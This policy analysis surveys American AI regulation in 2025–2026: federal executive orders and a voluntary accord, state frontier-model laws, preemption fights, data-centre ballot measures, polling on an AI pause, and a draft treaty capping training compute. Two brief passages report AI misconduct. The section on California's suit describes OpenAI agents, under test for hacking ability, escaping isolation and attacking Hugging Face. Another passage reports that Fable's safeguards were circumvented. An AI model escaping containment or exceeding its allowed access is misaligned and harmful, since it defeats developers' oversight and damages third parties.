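| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies | Set up a process for developers who volunteer to share models before release |
| Accord, 29 September 2026 | Nobody in law | Six companies promise controls, audits and board oversight |

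### The orders and the framework

In his December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of onerous laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

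An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge. One of its arguments, that states are regulating commerce beyond their borders, became harder to win in 2023. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. The threat to funding may have more effect. Courts expect Congress to set the conditions on federal grants, and the order applies only as far as federal law allows, but a state legislature may not want to risk its broadband money to test those limits.

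The March framework asked Congress to displace state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). It consisted of nonbinding recommendations (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Trump nearly abandoned the June order on testing models. He cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead, Newsday reported. The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. The version he signed allowed up to 30 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

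According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the signed order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models the process covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Officials presented the details to leading companies on 4 August but declined to publish them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the process seems to leave out models that anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime".

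Thierer's description has some support, because a developer that declines to volunteer has reason to fear what the government might do instead. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the controls came after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that they barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those Anthropic employed. By the time the department lifted the controls, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

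The innovation mandate therefore did not rule out a binding limit. The document in which Trump disclaimed any power to license models also left existing export law untouched, and the Commerce Department used that law to require a licence for two models.

### The September accord

Trump signed the accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, and called it "morally binding", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check the monitoring. An outside auditor would assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee would oversee the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the signatories agreed only that it might make sense "over time"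 to turn these steps into law.

The accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test, so a company could hire a lenient auditor, give it a narrow task and still keep its promise.

Some of the promises now have deadlines, so outsiders will at least be able to ask whether each company met them. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

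Breaking a promise might also have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated broken privacy promises as consumer deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But Ferguson has also warned that companies may use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors, so he may not want to turn the accord into something like a regulation.

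Voluntary cooperation carries an antitrust risk that a statute would not. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over their alleged coordination to slow AI development, Crowell & Moring reports. If Congress required the same precautions of every developer, none would need an agreement with its rivals. Companies that sincerely want a slower pace therefore have a reason to prefer binding rules.

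### What the federal standards centre may do

The Commerce Department already has an office that could check the companies' work, founded under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it and recast it as "pro-innovation", arguing that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). The office recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

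CAISSI may test models under voluntary agreements, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and may help industry write voluntary standards. Its remit, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

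CAISI has no authority to demand access to a model, delay a release or order a correction, and officials do not have to heed its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, although it seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the company withdrew it.

In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre does not seem to have stopped completely, since its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. By November the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press'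 *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

The loss of publication matters because an agency without legal powers can still put pressure on a company by telling the public what it found. Britain's AI Security Institute lacks legal powers too, but it publishes findings and has the prime minister's attention.

### Utah's HB 286

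In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House of Representatives who once worked for Google, proposed HB 286, a much milder law than a ban. It applied to developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fell on those earning at least $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), these developers would have had to publish a public safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. A company whose chatbot had a million monthly users, and which minors could foreseeably use, would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

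The original version of Utah's HB 286 would have allowed fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026). The bill would not have stopped anyone from building or releasing a model.

On 27 January, a committee backed a revised version of Utah's HB 286 by eight votes to none (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo to the Republican leader of the state Senate. In the one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), officials called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but did not identify any provision they objected to. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns without explaining them (KUER, 2026).

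HB 286 never got a floor vote. Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate, but BillTrack50 (2026) shows no transfer from the House before the bill died on 6 March. White House pressure is the most likely cause, although the timing leaves some doubt. The House put the bill on hold on 5 February, a week before the memo, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). But Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that White House officials had spent weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had told him that no changes would satisfy them. The pressure may therefore have come before the delay.

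Trump's December order did not require any of this. He had told his advisers not to ask Congress to override state child safety laws, and one of the two plans in HB 286 covered child protection. The memo had no legal force either, since a president cannot veto a state bill. It could work only because Republicans control Utah's legislature and many of them did not want to oppose a Republican president. Here a political priority seems to have had more effect than the order's threats of lawsuits and lost funding.

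Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary on 23 June by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, and he will enter the state Senate in 2027. Local primaries depend on many things besides AI, but his victory suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on the subject and keep the support of Republican voters. More than 50 Republican state legislators also wrote to Trump asking him to stop obstructing state AI laws, which they considered consistent with conservative principles.

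### What California and New York dropped before signature

Democratic governors have signed laws on frontier models, but only after the strictest duties were removed. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, then a state senator. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Wiener had already dropped a proposed state agency and accepted limits on the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred.

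Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not a company was using it in a high-risk setting. He feared that the bill would curtail innovation in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

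Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The two measures compare as follows:

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training, publish a redacted copy and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down completely | No such duty |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such duty |
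| Outside audit | Every year | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million |

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Like SB 1047, it singles out large models and large companies. Newsom could say that a false sense of security matters less when a law only requires disclosure. But since he signed SB 53, his objection to regulating by size cannot have been decisive in his veto of SB 1047. The larger difference between the bills was in what they required of companies.

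New York's RAISE Act changed in the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. According to PYMNTS, the final law makes developers disclose their risk assessments and their plans for reducing the risks. It is stricter than SB 53 on incident reporting, which it requires within 72 hours.

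Both governors kept the duties that are easy for a large developer to meet, such as publishing a plan, and removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which could have kept a finished model off the market. The ban would also have required someone to decide how much risk was unreasonable, a judgement the disclosure duties leave to the company.

Connecticut's SB 5 is a broader AI law. Governor Ned Lamont signed it in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him in May to veto it, arguing that it risked fragmenting regulation, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lamont had earlier threatened to veto a 2024 bill that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

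California left audits out of SB 53. Illinois now requires safety audits, however, and California has since enacted a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. The accord may make it harder for companies to oppose such laws, because six of them have promised to hire auditors voluntarily.

### California's suit against OpenAI

States can also act through the courts, without new legislation. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. In such a case, a court can order a company to pay and sometimes to change how it works. The state's lawyers can also demand internal documents that SB 53 does not require companies to publish.

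California will have to persuade the court that OpenAI should have foreseen what its agents would do. OpenAI can reply that it intended to keep them isolated and that they escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. The state will probably answer that the company was testing the agents' ability to hack, so it had reason to expect they would try.

A judgment might take years and would bind only OpenAI, but the prospect of similar suits gives every developer a reason to be more careful. Lawsuits offer less protection against a catastrophe, because a court cannot undo the damage and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

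The Trump administration would find it hard to oppose the suit on principle. Its task force exists to challenge state AI laws, while Trump and Ferguson have both promised to strictly enforce existing laws against bad conduct, according to Baker Botts.

### Preemption: a ceiling or a floor

The industry has responded to state laws mainly by seeking preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The federal law can set a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them.

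In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, into a budget bill, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Five months later Trump pursued part of the same aim through his executive order. In June 2026 the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, proposed a three-year freeze alongside federal duties. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against it, warning that companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. Transformer reports that the preemption clause was too broad for most Democrats and all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

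The July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace less state law. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but state rules that protect minors would survive. Trahan's November revision would instead make the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed.

If Fiefia revived HB 286 in 2027, the July version would probably void its requirements for a public safety plan and incident reports but leave the child protection plan in force. If federal law set a floor instead, Utah could keep any duty that went further than federal law. The federal 72-hour limit for reporting incidents would replace the 15-day deadlines in HB 286 and California law. A floor would therefore give Utah residents more protection without preventing Illinois from requiring stricter audits.

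Companies would still face different rules in different states, and they want federal preemption to end this. Their case is good where the differences add cost but no safety, as when each state requires the same incident report in its own format. It is weaker where Congress has enacted nothing, because preemption would then leave developers with no duty.

Lawmakers had not agreed on the question by early December, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress from January, generally prefer a floor. A Republican filibuster or Trump's veto could block one, leaving the states with the powers they have now.

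### Would preemption save $600 billion?

To support preemption, CCIA cites a November 2025 estimate by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because businesses would adopt AI faster. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much productivity and taxable income would rise if adoption were faster.

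A rough calculation shows how large the effect would have to be. Federal taxes raise about 17 per cent of national output, so the extra revenue implies extra output of

$561 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ $3.3 trillion

American output will probably total around $370 trillion over the decade, and preemption would have to raise it by an average of about 0.9 per cent. That would be a very large gain from removing one kind of regulation, and it would be possible only if state laws were a major obstacle to businesses that want to use AI.

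CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131, about one in nine, became law. An estimate that assumed states would enact most proposed bills would greatly overstate the burden. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it does not count any harm that state laws prevent.

Even if Wagener is right about state AI laws as a whole, little of the saving would come from displacing laws on frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on a handful of very large developers. A hospital or an accounting firm that wants to use a chatbot has nothing to file under either law. The FRONTIER Act's ceiling would displace rules for developers and leave most other state AI laws alone, so its supporters cannot cite the $600 billion as its benefit.

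## Data-centre restrictions and the 2026 elections

While governors were removing the strictest duties from state AI laws, American voters approved binding limits on data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, communities in ten states voted on data-centre measures, and voters chose the stricter option almost everywhere. The measures restrict what companies may build on a piece of land but do not regulate what AI models may do.

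### Counting the measures

Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, found that voters favoured limits in 40 of the 41 local measures it counted, as Giella (2026) reported in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects are approved.

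Other counts are higher. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45 measures, and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 approved restrictions. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) gives Ballotpedia's own figure for the whole of 2026 as at least 50. The counts probably differ partly because sources disagree on what counts as one measure. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents voted separately on four parcels next to one proposed data centre. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists 21 measures if each parcel counts separately and 18 if the four count as one. Adding the votes that removed a mayor and three city commissioners from office raises the 21 to 25.

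Eleven of the Ohio measures ban a class of data centre outright. Elsewhere voters chose milder or temporary rules.

| Kind of limit | Place | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Hubbard, Ohio | No data centres in the city |
| Size cap | Trenton and six other Ohio cities | No data centre above 25 megawatts |
| Public vote | Grove City, Ohio | A citywide vote on any project that covers 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day |
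| Financial guarantee | Perry, Ohio | A bond to back promises about jobs and tax revenue before a company receives tax incentives, plus noise rules |
| Temporary ban | A community in Kansas | No data centre using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years, unless voters lift the ban sooner |

A 25-megawatt cap works much like a compute threshold. It allows ordinary data centres and blocks the largest ones, whose power demand worries people most. Critics say the number has no clear technical basis and is difficult to measure, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

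### Trenton's charter amendment

Trenton, a city near Cincinnati with about 8,200 registered voters, changed its zoning law in 2025 to allow data centres in an industrial district. On 16 December 2025, the city gave Prologis, a property company, a zoning certificate for a planned data centre there that would draw 250 megawatts.

Five residents then petitioned to amend the city's charter, its equivalent of a constitution, to prohibit data centres above 25 megawatts. The charter required signatures from 10 per cent of the "electors". The council took this to mean everyone registered to vote, which meant 820 signatures. The residents took it to mean the 1,277 people who had voted at the last general election, which meant 128. They had collected 336. The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the residents and ordered a vote, according to WVXU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must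 go before voters* (2026). About 80 per cent voted for the ban.

Six days later the residents' lawyers demanded that the city revoke Prologis's certificate. Prologis sued the city in federal court on 12 November. It argues that the amendment is unconstitutional and cannot apply to its project, because Ohio law gives a vested right to a developer that has obtained valid permits and spent a lot of money in reliance on them. The residents reply that a charter overrides conflicting zoning provisions. They have also asked to join the case because they do not trust the city to defend a ban it opposed. WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026) reports their allegation that officials worked with the Ohio Chamber of Commerce against the measure and that the council proposed financial benefits for residents conditional on the ban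 failing. The city says it will defend the lawsuit.

Prologis seems to have the better case for its own site, because it had its certificate months before residents began collecting signatures. It says it had spent more than $31 million by June 2026 and has now spent $42.3 million (WCPO, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*, 2026). A judge might give less weight to the later $11 million, because Prologis knew by then a ban was possible. Construction continues. If Prologis wins only on vested rights, the cap would still apply to later projects.

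Courts have also kept some measures from having effect. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a data-centre zone collected 21,029 valid signatures when they needed 15,611, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. A judge then ruled that the county's charter did not allow a referendum on an ordinance, according to Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*. In Emporia, Kansas, a court ordered a vote on a ban but suspended the ban's legal effect whatever the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Data Center Bans Go to Voters in 3 Towns Before Nov 3* (2026).

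A ban passed by voters may last longer than one made by officials. Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by popular vote in June, and a campaigner told Governing that future councils could not overturn it, "even if data center developers wanted to spend money" on friendly candidates.

### Power bills or fear of AI

Most people who oppose data centres give local reasons. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent opposed building one in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities, the researchers wrote in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Thirteen per cent cited distrust of AI and its makers.

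The two motives are hard to separate completely. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in its exit poll that people who think AI does more harm than good oppose a data centre near them, while those who think it will help society are more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, that the buildings represent both the fear of losing one's job to AI and rising energy prices. Neither is a fear of superintelligence. Voters worried about unemployment might accept a very powerful model that created jobs, and those worried about electricity bills might accept a data centre that paid for its own power.

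The results also overstate opposition in the country as a whole, because measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. The eleven Ohio bans won between 61 and 82 per cent of the vote, but in October a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University found that 57 per cent of adults supported legal restrictions and megawatt caps.

### How much building the limits prevent

A town can keep a data centre off its own land, but the company can build in the next county. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans across the United States had delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts should come into service by 2027. The delayed projects are equal to about

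2.3 ÷ 38 ≈ 6 per cent

of that capacity, and a delay is not a cancellation. The same article says that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under an Ohio cap.

The limits could have more effect if more places adopted them. Each one removes a site and makes the others more attractive, so communities that had welcomed data centres may face more proposals and start to object. The National Law Review's lawyers expect sites that already have approval and power to gain value, which would help the companies that own them and make it harder for newcomers to catch up. None of this would stop a developer from training a more capable model in an existing data centre.

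States can impose broader restrictions than towns can. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, and MultiState links the later wave of local measures to that veto. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott announced that the state would stop issuing new permits, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised a moratorium on construction. An Ohio group that missed the 2026 ballot is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban large data centres statewide.

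### The bill to halt construction everywhere

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of the House from New York, have proposed a national version. Their bill would ban the building or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a law to stop AI companies from releasing products that threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The bill cites warnings about extinction, but its main provision would also appeal to people who only want less noise and cheaper electricity. A coalition of these people and those worried about extinction could be much larger than either group.

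The halt would apply in every state, so a company could escape it only by going abroad. The bill would therefore restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect humanity, workers and the environment from AI. Read literally, this restriction might cover most of the world. President Trump opposes a halt but also wants to keep data centres in the United States. After the midterms, he threatened to penalise American companies that build them overseas.

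The halt would not stop companies from training models in the data centres they already have. Its main value to supporters of AI safety might be as leverage, because companies that needed more computing power would have a reason to ask Congress for a safety law, much as British embryologists asked for regulation after narrowly avoiding a total ban. But the companies would lobby for the weakest law that would end the halt.

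Congress does not appear to have voted on the bill. According to Crowell & Moring, the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a different one, which would change federal permitting and direct the energy regulator to protect customers from the electricity costs that data centres add. That bill addresses the complaint about electricity prices but would not restrict AI development. If it works, it could make a halt less appealing to voters who care mainly about their electricity bills.

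### What opinion polls show about a ban

Unlike the local measures, polls ask about AI itself. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) concern its pace. Common Dreams reported the details of the Data for Progress poll on the Sanders–Casar proposal, and later covered a Politico survey in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence. The poll in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* contrasted caution with speed.

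| Pollster and date | Sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
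| Data for Progress, about early September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Whether to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 27% right, 8% too slowly |
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Whether companies should build AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |
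| Politico, before the midterms | Americans | Pause more advanced models or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |

The 64 per cent in AP-NORC's poll is almost the same as Pew's figure from February, before the summer's break-ins. The comparison is rough, because Pew recorded a "not sure" answer and the published AP-NORC figures add up to almost 100 per cent without one. Among people in Pew's poll who gave an opinion, 75 per cent said "too quickly". Most people thought AI was moving too fast before the attack on Hugging Face, and there is no sign in the polls that the attack turned the public against AI's pace.

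Thinking that AI is moving too fast is also very different from wanting a ban. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation, but respondents did not have to choose between the two.

Support for a pause ranges from 48 to 68 per cent across polls. That gap is too wide to be sampling error, which is about three points in samples of this size, and the wording probably explains most of it. Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, while Data for Progress described a proposal and asked whether they supported it, a format that tends to produce agreement. Data for Progress also combined the pause with the ban, so its result doesn't show which part people supported. Its most useful finding is that 63 per cent of Republicans were in favour,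 since Republican leaders oppose binding rules.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September, in which very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Someone can hold these views and still support a ban on superintelligence alone, but they are harder to reconcile with the Sanders–Casar pause, which would also stop work on much less capable systems. No published account of these polls indicates that respondents heard about the list of precursors or about prison sentences for executives. The majorities are good evidence that a ban would not shock the public, but weak evidence that it would stay popular once people lost a product they used.

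The exit poll is weaker evidence of support for a ban than its headline figure suggests. NBC News found that 56 per cent of voters called the issue a "crucial" (23 per cent) or "major" (33 per cent) factor in their vote for Congress. Reports differ on whether the question covered data centres alone or AI as well. Voters could name several major factors, and the economy and corruption ranked higher. Some voters who called the issue crucial may have wanted more data centres, though probably few did, since 76 per cent opposed having one built in their community.

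### Money and organisation

The campaign group Data Center Resistance, which has an interest in a large figure, estimated that the technology industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI, but he has many political aims, so the whole sum should not be counted as spending on AI. AI companies also spent millions of dollars on both sides of Ohio races, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

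The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards.

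The local campaigns had little money but were well organised. Conserve Ohio, a coalition of lawyers and residents, helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures, which is why so many of them contain the same 25-megawatt cap. Citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the measures nationwide.

Research gives some reason to doubt that the spending changed many votes for candidates. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections have an average persuasive effect of about zero. They found larger effects in ballot-measure campaigns, where voters have no party label to guide them. On that evidence, the industry's money should have worked best on the data-centre measures, but the industry lost nearly all of them. Companies may spend most where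 they expect to lose, however, so the results don't show how the votes would have gone without the money.

The issue may have helped Democrats win their majorities in Congress. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 to 25 per cent, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. However, this is a correlation with voting intentions, and candidates who attacked data centres usually attacked high prices and Trump as well.

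Campaigners now want to turn this opposition against AI development itself. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable started a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least $1 million, the Associated Press reported. The campaign's model is the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which won advisory votes in many American towns and states.

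## A proposed international moratorium and the argument from competition

The nuclear freeze campaigners of the 1980s asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons at the same time, because few Americans would have accepted stopping alone. A national ban on AI development has the same difficulty. Neither Sobel's bill in Britain nor Sanders and Casar's in Congress could stop a developer in China, and opponents say that rivals would keep building. Some supporters of a ban have therefore proposed an international one.

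### The Statement on Superintelligence

The non-profit Future of Life Institute released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. The Future of Life Institute lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. People who agree on little else could sign because the text is so short. It leaves open who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, and what to do about a country that refused to stop.

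### What the draft treaty would forbid

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted the rules such a moratorium would need. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders believe that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

Under Article I of the draft, each country would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Like Sobel's definition, this one depends on what a system could do. But nobody would have to prove that a system met the definition, because the treaty would presume that anyone who broke its training limits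 without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

The limits in Article IV depend on the number of operations used in training:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology |
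| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Prohibited |

The ban would start at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause and a hundredth of that in the FRONTIER Act. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 operations. People could keep using them, partly because developers had already made many available for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

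A compute limit loses its force if researchers keep finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The largest cluster that anyone could run without monitoring would have the power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and together perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. At full speed, a training run of 10^24 operations would take

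10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

or about two years. After two years of progress at the estimated rate, a ninth of the operations would produce an equally capable model, and the same cluster could train it in under three months.

The treaty would therefore also forbid research that advances general-purpose AI or helps people evade inspection. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but argue that if the treaty limited only computing, AI would still advance through better algorithms.

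### How inspectors would check

Chips are easier to find than ideas because only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into a declared facility and register it. It would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

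At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access, because remote checks are not yet reliable. Their main task would be to tell whether chips were running an existing model, which the treaty allows, or training a new one. Intelligence agencies would use sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblower tips to search for undeclared chips.

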